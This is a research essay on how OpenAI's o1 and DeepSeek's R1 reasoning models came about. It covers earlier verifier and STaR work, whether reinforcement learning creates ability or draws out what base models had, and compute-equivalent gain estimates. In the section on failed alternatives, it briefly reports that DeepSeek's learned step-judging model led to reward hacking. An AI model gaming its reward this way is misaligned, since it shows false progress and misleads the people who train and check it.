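Brundage bases his version on OpenAI's record. In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, he writes that each time OpenAI improved its models by scaling them up, other companies matched it with a broadly similar recipe, typically within months and at most within a few years. They usually spent much less than OpenAI had, because they could use what researchers everywhere had published in the meantime. He says the necessary ingredients are "scale" (millions to billions of dollars' worth of computing and data) and "skill" (dozens to hundreds of talented scientists and engineers), and concludes that the United States has no secret ingredient that it can protect forever. He accepts the common comparison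 of R1 to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in the sense that Sputnik proved a fairly advanced country could reach orbit if it made a serious effort, but not that the Soviet Union was ahead in technology overall.

Amodei gives a different reason for the short lead. On a logarithmic curve like the one OpenAI published for o1, the early gains are cheap. When a company has spent only $100,000 on the new stage of training, going to $1 million is "enough to get huge gains". A similar improvement later might require going from $100 million to $1 billion. He wrote that in January 2025 every company was still near the start of this curve. He called this a "crossover point", at which several companies could temporarily produce good reasoning models if they had a strong base model. He predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose.

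Brundage and Amodei agree about R1 but disagree about what comes after it. Brundage thinks capable rivals will keep catching up, because nothing essential stays secret. Amodei thinks the need for money and chips will reduce their number, though not to a single winner. He told ChinaTalk that many companies would soon make models of R1's quality cheaply, while a smaller group, probably including DeepSeek, would spend far more on stronger ones. In his account, the cost of training would protect all the rich laboratories, whether or not any of them had found the original idea.

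Amodei considers R1 much less interesting as an innovation than V3, its base model. He credits V3 with real improvements, mostly in engineering efficiency, and thinks R1 was probably very cheap to make once V3 existed. His judgment calls for some caution because he was arguing for restrictions on chip exports to China, and that argument depends on chips being decisive. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* thought it strange that he never mentioned R1-Zero, which ARC Prize considered significantly more important than R1. The omission matters because R1-Zero showed how little the method required. But his point about V3 still holds. DeepSeek could copy a large insight within months partly because it had already done a lot of small-scale engineering, so the short lead depended on small advances too.

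Hoogland drew a broader conclusion from the release, "proliferation by default". He noted that a small model trained on R1's outputs beat GPT-4o on several hard math benchmarks, and he expected that advanced abilities would soon run on ordinary hardware. One respondent objected that even if everyone has the best models, some will have much more hardware to run them on. A laboratory that lost its lead in ideas could therefore still do much more with those ideas than its competitors.

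Neither Brundage nor Amodei rules out a runaway lead. Brundage allows that the United States might build dramatically better models than China if automated engineers set off an "intelligence explosion". Amodei thinks a country with a temporary lead might make it durable, because AI systems can eventually help build better ones. A lead of four months did not matter much when the product was a model good at mathematics and programming, but it could matter far more if the model were doing most of its developer's research.

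### Where the readings part

Each reading predicts different answers to five factual questions:

| Question | One large advance | Many small steps | Large insight, short lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many ideas did o1 need? | One or two that mattered | Many, built up over years | One or two that mattered |
| What did the training do? | Gave the model new abilities | Drew out abilities the base model had | Either |
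| How large was the gain? | Far above the usual pace | Close to the earlier trend | Far above the usual pace |
| How long was OpenAI alone? | Long enough to matter with more powerful AI | Briefly, since rivals were on the same path | Briefly, once the result was public |
| Why could others follow? | Conditions that may not recur | They already had most of the pieces | The method was simple and still cheap |

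A short lag fits the last two columns, and a large gain fits the first and the last. The first and last columns differ mainly over whether the laboratory that finds an idea can stay ahead, so choosing between them requires knowing why rivals caught up. If rivals relied on published groundwork or on OpenAI's own outputs, a more secretive laboratory might keep its next idea to itself for longer. If the idea was easy to guess once people knew it worked, secrecy would help only until the first release.

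The November 2023 prototype also supports more than one reading. An early prototype makes the progress look more gradual, as the granular reading requires, but it also lengthens OpenAI's lead. R1 was released about four months after o1-preview. If the prototype already contained the main idea, however, the gap between OpenAI's private discovery and a rival's working version could have been more than a year.

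## How many ideas went into o1, and how long they took

By early 2022, researchers had published all the main components of the method behind R1-Zero: written-out reasoning, automatic grading of final answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm suited to language models. OpenAI released o1-preview more than two and a half years later. Researchers spent much of that time combining the same components in other ways.

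### Earlier methods and what they lacked

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) came close to o1's method three years before o1. They tested their models on grade-school word problems that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve. They extrapolated that, with fine-tuning alone, a model would need about 10^16 parameters, some 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems.

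So they added a second model. They fine-tuned the first model, the generator, to write solutions. It wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained the second model, the verifier, to predict these marks. On a new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it scored highest. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

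The marks are the same kind of verifiable reward that DeepSeek later used for R1-Zero. But Cobbe and colleagues used them only to train the verifier, so the generator never learned from its own successes and failures. They observed that such models cannot correct their own errors, and that a solution that goes off course soon becomes unrecoverable. With a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose as the verifier chose among more solutions per problem, up to 400, and then fell, probably because a large enough batch contains wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. John Schulman, a member of the team, had led the work on PPO in 2017, so OpenAI had someone who knew how to train the generator with reinforcement learning.

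The same team found that the 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the problems when trained to write out a full solution, and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. According to Understanding AI, Google researchers showed in January 2022 that users could get a similar benefit without any training by putting a worked example in the prompt.

Giambattista Parascandolo had noticed much the same thing at OpenAI in 2021, and he showed his old slides in a talk for the OpenAI Forum in October 2024. He had told GPT-3 that a shop sold 29 bags of potatoes and then 17 more, each weighing 7 kilograms, and asked how many kilograms it sold in total. GPT-3 answered 46, the number of bags. When he told it to think first, it worked out 203 and 119 and added them to get 322. But the chains of thought were fragile, and the model could not keep them going for long. Developers also had few examples to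 train it on, because people rarely write down their inner monologue.

STaR, published by Zelikman and colleagues in 2022, got around this shortage by having the model write its own examples. The model attempts many problems, and the developer keeps the chains of thought that end in the right answer, fine-tunes the model on them, and repeats the process. DeepSeek did something similar in the third stage of training R1. STaR's weakness is that it discards failed attempts. If a model solves a problem in two out of eight attempts, it learns only from those two, whereas GRPO also makes the other six less probable.

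OpenAI's next published step, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (May 2023), relied on more human help. Hunter Lightman and colleagues trained a verifier to judge each step of a solution separately. According to Understanding AI, this worked better on a harder set of problems than judging whole solutions did, but OpenAI had no good way to check the steps automatically. It hired people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. Extending the method to new subjects would presumably have required many more labels.

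*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024, which reduced the computing resources needed for reinforcement learning. In the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek writes that its earlier work on reinforcement learning, including *DeepSeekMath*, depended heavily on supervised data, which takes a long time to collect. R1 built on GRPO, but o1 probably did not, because OpenAI reportedly had its own method working in 2023.

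### What happened inside OpenAI

That date comes from *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*, a 2025 TechCrunch article based partly on interviews with the researchers. Lightman joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on MathGen, a team that was teaching models to solve high-school competition problems. TechCrunch reports that OpenAI made the breakthrough in 2023 by combining a language model with reinforcement learning and test-time compute, and called it first Q* and later Strawberry. It adds that none of these techniques was new by itself. The article is less reliable on who invented what, because it says the breakthrough allowed OpenAI to introduce chain of thought, which Google's researchers had described in January 2022.

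A team led by Daniel Selsam then developed the method further, and its work became part of a larger project to build o1. The project needed staff and graphics processors that OpenAI could have used elsewhere. Lightman told TechCrunch that the company backed the project once the researchers had shown their evidence.

The evidence for this history varies a good deal in quality:

| Date | Event | Evidence |
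|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Parascandolo tests step-by-step prompting on GPT-3 | His own account, with slides |
| 2022 | Lightman begins work on competition mathematics | His own account; the team's name comes from the press |
| 2023 | OpenAI gets the combined method to work | Press report, partly from named researchers |
| November 2023 | A model called Q* solves unfamiliar math problems | Press reports; OpenAI published no details |
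| November 2023 | Staff write to OpenAI's board about a dangerous discovery | Unconfirmed; Reuters could not review the letter |
| July 2024 | The name Strawberry reaches the press | Press report; Noam Brown later confirmed the name |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | OpenAI's announcement |

Reuters reported in November 2023 that Q* could do mathematics at the level of grade-school students. Ten months later, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME. If the report was accurate, the method improved a great deal between its first success and its release, which fits the view that progress comes from many small insights. But Reuters didn't give the model's size, and a small early model could have performed poorly even if the main idea was already complete.

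Two of o1's researchers remember a moment when they became convinced. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview from shortly after the release, Lightman said that he and his colleagues had built several special-purpose systems for mathematics, and that one day a model trained with the new method beat all of those systems. When he read its chains of thought, he saw it get stuck, identify its mistake and look for another approach, which he had not expected from a model that just predicts one token after another.

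Brown dated his own big moment to about the same time. The researchers had often discussed how to get a model to backtrack. Then they decided to let it think for longer, "at least as a baseline", and it began to backtrack without further help. A baseline is a simple method that researchers run mainly for comparison with cleverer ones.

Both men describe recognizing a result rather than the moment when someone had the idea, and there may not have been such a moment. Lightman told Sequoia Capital that Brown had asked at several points why they didn't let the model think for longer, and that the model improved each time they did. Parascandolo said that many people had been hoping for a way to have models develop their own reasoning through reinforcement learning. The model that convinced Lightman had also come after "a bunch of fixes and changes", which he did not list. When a colleague asked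 at the OpenAI Forum about failed directions, the answer was that there were probably hundreds.

These accounts fit a long series of attempts in which one result stood out. But the researchers may have exaggerated that result's importance, because they were speaking within weeks of a successful launch, when it is natural to describe earlier work as leading up to a turning point. None of them gave a date for the turning point.

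### Wrong guesses and failed alternatives

Soon after the first press reports about Q*, Understanding AI guessed that it combined a language model with the kind of tree search DeepMind had used in AlphaGo, its Go program. A tree search explores several possible continuations from each point, and a second network estimates which are promising. The guess was reasonable, because Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had just argued for this combination, and OpenAI had hired Brown, who was known for programs that played poker and Diplomacy. The article also considered whether a model could backtrack by simply writing more text, and concluded that this "wouldn't scale well". R1 backtracks this way, and so does o1, judging by the examples OpenAI has published.

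Interconnects made a more detailed guess just after the release of o1-preview. OpenAI was charging $60 per million output tokens, which seemed too much for a model of that size if it wrote only one chain of thought. The blog therefore suggested that o1 wrote several candidates for each step, scored them and continued from the best. It also guessed that OpenAI had paid skilled annotators to write long examples of reasoning. OpenAI's staff had already said that o1 was a single model, but Interconnects suspected that this was incomplete. It was right about one point that matters for R1, that the choice of algorithm counts for less than the data and how developers set up the task.

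Two months later Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, and his colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI published Tülu 3. In the last stage of training, they rewarded the model only for answers that a program could check. They called this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", which is now the usual name. Tülu 3 came too late to contribute to o1, and it did not write the very long chains of thought that made o1 stand out. But Lambert had expected o1 to be more complicated even though he was working on something close to the simple method himself.

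Nobody outside OpenAI can prove that these guesses about o1 were wrong, but Brown called its method a "clean, scalable approach", which is a poor description of a tree search with a separate scorer.

DeepSeek tried tree search and scoring individual reasoning steps early in its work on R1, but gave both up. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that it was hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct. Labels from other models were not good enough, and people could not label steps on the scale required. Using a learned model to judge steps also led to reward hacking.

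For tree search, DeepSeek prompted the model to divide its answers into marked steps and used a second network, called a value model, to guide the search. It then trained both models on the answers the search found, and repeated the process. But a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend from each point. The search could then get stuck on solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. DeepSeek also struggled to train a value model good enough for each round to improve on the last.

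DeepSeek found that both techniques could still help at test time, for example when choosing among finished answers. It gives no scores for its failed training runs, and it warns that they do not prove the methods can't work. The simple method, reinforcement learning on final answers, also failed at first, and DeepSeek might have listed it among its unsuccessful attempts if it had stopped after its early experiments. Those experiments, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful gain on the AIME, apparently because the method needs a strong base model.

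In hindsight, the idea looks easier to find than it was. Before o1, the published evidence favored other methods. AlphaGo had relied on search to beat a champion, and in OpenAI's own experiments, judging each step had worked better than judging whole solutions. Many researchers also doubted that a language model could recover from its mistakes. The winning method is simple to state, but somebody had to try it on a large enough model, for long enough, to learn that it was better than the more sophisticated options. So the simplicity of an idea is poor evidence that other laboratories were about to find it.

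### Counting the ideas

Whether o1 was one insight or many depends partly on how one counts. Counting components makes o1 look like many. R1-Zero needed five, which researchers at several organizations had worked on for years: a base model, written-out reasoning, a check on the final answer, a reinforcement learning algorithm and room to write very long solutions. But the number depends on how finely one divides the components. The base model alone incorporates the transformer and many later improvements, and DeepSeek also needed an unusual clipping range and programs to generate test cases, which few people would list among the important ideas in AI.

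If a new combination of existing parts counts as one idea, then o1 is a single idea, which is roughly how TechCrunch presents it. But by that rule, so is nearly every invention. The verifiers that Cobbe and colleagues built in 2021 were also a new combination, though few people remember them as a breakthrough. They improved results as much as using a model 30 times larger, which on paper is more than the ninefold compute-equivalent gain that Epoch AI estimated for o1. The comparison favors the verifiers, because they worked on much easier problems and needed 100 solutions to each.

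A third rule is to count decisions to scale something up. Brown told Sequoia Capital that after GPT-2 and GPT-3 it was fairly clear that more data and more processors would produce better models, but that it still took years to get to GPT-4. He expected that o1's method, also a simple idea, would take a lot of work to run on a large scale. Lightman added that many of the problems OpenAI solves are engineering problems. By this rule, OpenAI differed from others in its willingness to commit people and processors to the method. That was probably a series of decisions as well, since Brown said that OpenAI's leaders had kept investing in this direction through the early setbacks.

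Counting the ideas would not settle how lumpy the advance was, because lumpiness depends on each idea's share of the gain. Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on the AIME by 62.3 percentage points. If the four additions to the base model produced no gain unless all four were present, removing any one would lose all 62.3 points. By that measure each addition would account for 100% of the gain, and the shares would add up to 400%. Giving all the credit to whichever addition came last would make the advance as lumpy as possible, while dividing it equally would give each a quarter. The additions are not quite that interdependent, because written-out reasoning helps even without the others, but they depend on each other so much that no way of dividing the credit is obviously right.

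To judge whether one project could pull ahead of the others, the most useful thing to count is what it had that its rivals lacked. Anyone could read about the components. In 2023 only OpenAI seems to have known one important thing, that this simple combination worked, and it also had whatever software it had built to run it. That supports, in a limited sense, the two readings on which a single idea mattered, because the idea was so valuable only to a laboratory that already had everything else.

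By September 2024, OpenAI may not have been the only company that knew this. In the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek describes an experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released in August 2024. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek writes that it conducted these experiments "prior to the launch" of o1. The wording is ambiguous, because DeepSeek is arguing that the base model could not have learned from o1's outputs, which requires only that the model, not the experiments, came before o1. If DeepSeek did run the experiments before o1's launch on 12 September, it had found the basic method on its own, and OpenAI was ahead only in how far it had taken that method.

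## Whether the training adds ability or draws out what the base model had

R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose by 62 percentage points during training. The new method's share of the credit depends on what DeepSeek-V3-Base could already do. If pretraining had given the model the ability to solve such problems, and reinforcement learning only made it use that ability reliably, the jump was sudden but most of its value came from years of gradual work on base models. If reinforcement learning created an ability that the base model lacked, more of the credit belongs to the insight.

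The compute used in the two stages is weak evidence that the ability came from the base model. Epoch AI's *how far can reasoning models scale* puts the reinforcement learning for R1 at about 6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, roughly 20% of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. But a last step that uses little compute can still be the one that adds the ability, so researchers have looked for more direct evidence by comparing what models can do before and after the training.

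### How the base model can overtake

Most of this research uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, because the probability of failing all 100 is 0.98^100, or about 0.13. A test with one attempt would make the same model look almost unable to solve the problem.

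Training can therefore raise pass@1 and lower pass@100. Take a test with only two problems:

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 2% | 21% | 93% |
| After training | 95% | 0.1% | 48% | 55% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt, but with 100 attempts the base model does far better, because the base model still solves problem B occasionally. Training might make the model worse at B because it has few correct solutions to learn from. In groups of 16 solutions, 72% of the groups for B contain no correct solution and so have no effect on the update, while problem A affects nearly every update. If the approach that works for A is wrong for B, the model gets worse at B.

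*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics, the researchers used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and gave each model the same prompt before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems at small *k*, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at *k* = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

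A model can also reach the right answer by luck, given enough attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even random guessing would find the answer within 1,000 attempts about 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the AIME problems that the base model rarely solved. They found at least one valid chain for five of the six problems they could judge. Programming showed the same pattern, where a model is very unlikely to pass every test case by guessing.

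They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. These were about as probable as the solutions the base model tended to write, though they checked only two problems. They concluded that the base model sets the limit on what the trained model can do.

However, pass@k credits the base model with a correct solution even if nobody could pick it out without already knowing the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a majority vote over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. An ability that shows up in two attempts out of 100 has little practical value until something makes it reliable. So even if Yue and colleagues are right about the limit, the training may account for most of the reasoning model's usefulness. They also left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model.

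### A few choices in each solution

Researchers can also test what the training adds by finding where the trained model's choices differ from the base model's. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then ran both models on the same text. Wherever the models' most probable next tokens differed, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice, and the base model supplied every other token. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

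The trained model usually began with "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with that word and write the rest itself, it recovered 35% of the gain from training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens can bring a base model close to its trained counterpart. A word or two is unlikely to teach a model any mathematics, which suggests that the base model already had some of the ability.

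The other 4% of choices, about 250 in an average solution of 6,200 tokens, were harder to replace. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not give the same benefit. Using the base model's most probable token at the points of disagreement gave only 14.7% accuracy. The base model could write nearly all of a good solution, but it needed the trained model to make these choices.

These experiments count against distribution sharpening, the simplest version of the drawing-out view. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes it as the view that training mainly concentrates probability on outputs that were already plausible under the model. If that is right, sharpening the probabilities directly should work about as well as training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this by raising the probability of each complete solution to a power. With a power of four, for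 example, two solutions with probabilities of 60% and 40% would come up about 84% and 16% of the time. The paper reports that this nearly matched reinforcement learning, and sometimes beat it, on tests including MATH500, a set of contest problems mostly easier than the AIME.

Zhang and colleagues had much less success with the method. It raised the small Qwen model's accuracy on MATH500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for reinforcement learning, and brought no consistent gain on the AIME. Their limit of 8,192 tokens may partly explain this, since more of the AIME solutions ended without an answer after sharpening. But at least on hard problems, reinforcement learning seems to do more than make the model's most likely solutions even more likely.

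### Evidence that training creates new ability

Liu and colleagues (2025) tested longer training in a project called ProRL. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes their results as evidence that prolonged reinforcement learning can produce behaviors that the base model does not show even when sampled many times. If that holds generally, the limit that Yue and colleagues measured may apply only to short training runs.

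Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, suggest how new ability could arise from old skills. They generated problems in four algebraic systems, disguised as tasks such as combining knitting instructions, so that models could not have memorized the answers. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on problems with two to five operations in a row. Before training, the models failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they could solve 22.6% of those problems at least one time in eight, and their success rate on that 22.6% averaged about 60%.

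A gradual improvement in small skills can look like the sudden arrival of a new ability. Suppose a problem has five steps, and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). If training raises the success rate for each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem about 17% of the time. Slightly more than doubling the success rate for each step has raised the rate for the whole problem about seventyfold.

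Whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. A model that solves a problem in 0.24% of attempts has a 27% chance of solving it within 128 attempts and a 91% chance within 1,000. With 128 attempts, Wang and colleagues would usually conclude that such a model lacked the ability before training, while someone who allowed 1,000 would usually conclude that it already had the ability. There is no particular reason to prefer either number.

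The results also depend on the choice of problems. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that, in controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Researchers who use ordinary mathematics and programming problems, which pretraining covers well, tend to find no new ability, while those who do find it often use artificial tasks.

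A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from problems beyond that edge, because every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can build on new ideas, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can find them, because a teacher supplied them.

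A more informative reward might make the teacher unnecessary. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can teach a model behavior it had almost no chance of producing before, if the reward is correct and "sufficiently dense", meaning it gives feedback often enough to guide the model towards the goal. R1-Zero's reward depended almost entirely on the final answer, so this result is better evidence of what reinforcement learning could do than of what it did in R1.

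### What the base model has to bring

The same training can work much better on one base model than on another of the same size. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues showed this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) by training Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor at the game, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only 30%.

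They traced the difference to four habits: checking results, abandoning an approach that fails, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen already did these things more often before training. When they first fine-tuned Llama on examples that contained the habits, it caught up with Qwen during reinforcement learning, even if the solutions in the examples were wrong. Examples with placeholder text in place of reasoning left it at 30–35%, so extra length alone was not enough. Llama also matched Qwen's improvement after further pretraining on web pages about mathematics that had been selected and processed to emphasize the habits.

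This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning relied on habits the base model already had, at least in a small model playing one game. It also shows that a developer can supply missing habits fairly easily. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes that developers should choose late pretraining data both for its immediate effect on scores and for the skills that reinforcement learning will need.

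Results from Qwen models have also misled researchers. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded models at random or for wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math still became substantially more accurate, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts. A random reward does not depend on what the solution says, so the model cannot have learned any mathematics from it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* attributes the gains to memorized answers that the training drew out, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also attributes them to contamination, the leaking of test problems into the pretraining data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studies random rewards on data that the researchers believe Qwen had not seen. They point to clipping, which as a side effect changes how varied the model's outputs are even when the reward carries no information.

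*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* notes that the surprising gains came from the Qwen family of base models. These gains are therefore weak evidence about R1, which DeepSeek built on a different model. But they are a reason to distrust general claims based only on Qwen, and most of the experiments described here, on both sides of the dispute, used Qwen.

Worked examples can replace reinforcement learning. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning. The resulting model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. They could also make the model continue by appending "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which raised its AIME score from 50% to 57%. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the *s1* result as proof that the ability to reason is latent in the pretrained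 model. A thousand examples can show a model how to use the mathematics it already knows, but they are too few to teach it much more.

DeepSeek ran the most useful comparison for R1 itself. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B with large-scale reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and trained another to imitate R1's outputs (distillation), using the 800,000 examples from R1's own training. The table also includes R1-Zero and the model from *s1*, which started from a fine-tuned relative of Qwen2.5-32B.

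| Starting model | Further training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 worked examples | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 800,000 examples from R1's training | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Reinforcement learning (R1-Zero) | 77.9% |

With similar reinforcement learning, the larger base model scored 31 points higher. Some of that gap may come from differences in the training data or in the computation per step. But the distilled model shows that a 32-billion-parameter network can reach 72.6%, so lack of capacity does not explain why reinforcement learning reached only 47%. Either reinforcement learning could not produce the better ways of reasoning from the smaller base model, or it would have needed far more training to do so.

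Yue and colleagues found that a smaller model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every *k* they measured. They infer that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, brings in new patterns of reasoning. This raises a difficulty for their view of R1, because R1 must have got those patterns from somewhere. If they came from DeepSeek-V3-Base, then pretraining had already given that model much that smaller base models lacked. Otherwise, reinforcement learning created at least some of them. Their experiments cannot settle this, because they did not include a base model of that size.

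### The same idea in 2021

A LessWrong comment, *Here’s something that confuses me about o1/o3*, asks why progress was so slow when people had been discussing reinforcement learning on chains of thought since 2022. One possible answer is that base models were not yet capable enough. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that a base model must reach a minimum level of ability before reinforcement learning helps.

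The models of 2021 had probably reached that level on easy problems. OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of grade-school word problems. If it had had a 20.6% chance of solving each problem, 84% of groups of eight solutions would have contained at least one correct one. The models would not have reached that level on contest problems. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 600 groups of 16 solutions contains a correct one, and nearly all the computation is wasted.

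If Yue and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning in 2021 could only have made models reliable at problems they could already solve within a few hundred attempts. OpenAI was already getting part of that benefit by using verifiers to choose among 100 solutions. Reinforcement learning would have achieved this with less computation, but it would not have produced anything like o1. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that more was possible, because a model could have mastered single steps before moving on to longer problems. It would still have needed some initial success on each kind of step.

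Gandhi and colleagues' experiment is the best argument that the idea could have worked earlier. Models in 2021 rarely corrected themselves, but OpenAI could have paid people to write examples of checking and backtracking, and the solutions would not have had to be right. However, the Llama model that responded so well to such examples dates from 2024 and had much better pretraining than anything available in 2021. Similarly, the 1,000 examples in *s1* could work only because the model already knew a lot of mathematics. Zhang and colleagues' experiment also suggests that pretraining mattered, since a 2021 model might have learned when to write "wait" but would still have had to write the other 96% of the solution.

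DeepSeek's failures suggest that size was not the main thing earlier models lacked. The training failed on DeepSeek's early 7-billion-parameter model but worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model of about the same size. GPT-3 was already 25 times that size in 2020. The results on the two small models probably differed because of their pretraining data, although DeepSeek may also have improved its training method in the meantime. The data improved through many small steps over several years, as the granular reading would predict.

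So the idea would probably have brought a modest gain in 2021, on easy mathematics, and the gain seen in o1 required better base models. The first one good enough may have been GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, the same year the company reportedly got the new method working. If so, reasoning training differs from Byrnes's example of the wheeled suitcase, which people could have made long before anyone did.

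## How large the jump was

R1-Zero gained 62 percentage points on the AIME during training, but scores on a single exam are a poor way to compare this gain with earlier advances in AI. Researchers have tried two broader measures. They estimated that getting the same improvement without reasoning training would have taken roughly ten times as much training compute. They also compared the best models with the earlier trend across many tests, and found that reasoning training initially put them less than a year ahead of it.

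### Training compute as a yardstick

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. Larger training runs reliably produce higher scores, so the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to test score for models in one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divided it by the compute used for the corresponding model without reasoning training.

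Amodei gives a hypothetical example in which a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. If a new method raises the $10 million model's score to 60% at almost no extra cost, the method's compute-equivalent gain is 10.

This calculation gives the ninefold gain for o1 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI also found gains of the same order on two sets of competition mathematics. The reasoning models had most likely used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were compared with, so a bigger training run explains very little of the gain.

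Epoch found a similar but very uncertain gain for Anthropic's Claude models. It compared the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the second was the first with reasoning training added. Estimates of the gain ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x. Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can also run without extended thinking, Epoch could separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers. The two contributed about equally, so each accounts for a factor of about 3.2 in a tenfold gain, since the gains multiply.

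The second of those factors costs money every time someone uses the model. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20, so a question could take 20 to 60 times as many tokens as before. A model trained with ten times the compute would cost only about 3.2 times as much per token if its developer split the increase evenly between a larger network and more data. Reasoning training therefore saved a lot of training compute partly by moving the expense to the user.

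The estimate is also rough because an S-shaped curve flattens near the top, where a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute. Suppose a model starts at 50% correct, and successive tenfold increases in compute raise its score to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. A reasoning model that scores 90% would then have a gain equivalent to about 160 times the starting compute, and one that scores 95% would have a gain equivalent to about 880 times.

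Epoch also ignored other improvements in method, which probably makes its estimate too low. Suppose ten times the compute adds 20 points by itself, but the larger models also used better methods and gained 30. The fitted curve attributes all 30 points to compute. A reasoning model that gains 20 points then seems to have a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(2/3), or about 4.6, when the correct figure is 10.

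The compute figures are uncertain too. A data table that Epoch AI published later lists GPT-4o's training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 operations, an estimate derived from benchmark scores. If the August calculation used an estimate of this kind, its compute figure was partly based on the same sort of evidence that the curve was supposed to explain. The researchers call their results highly uncertain, but they see fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some tests.

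### How many years of progress

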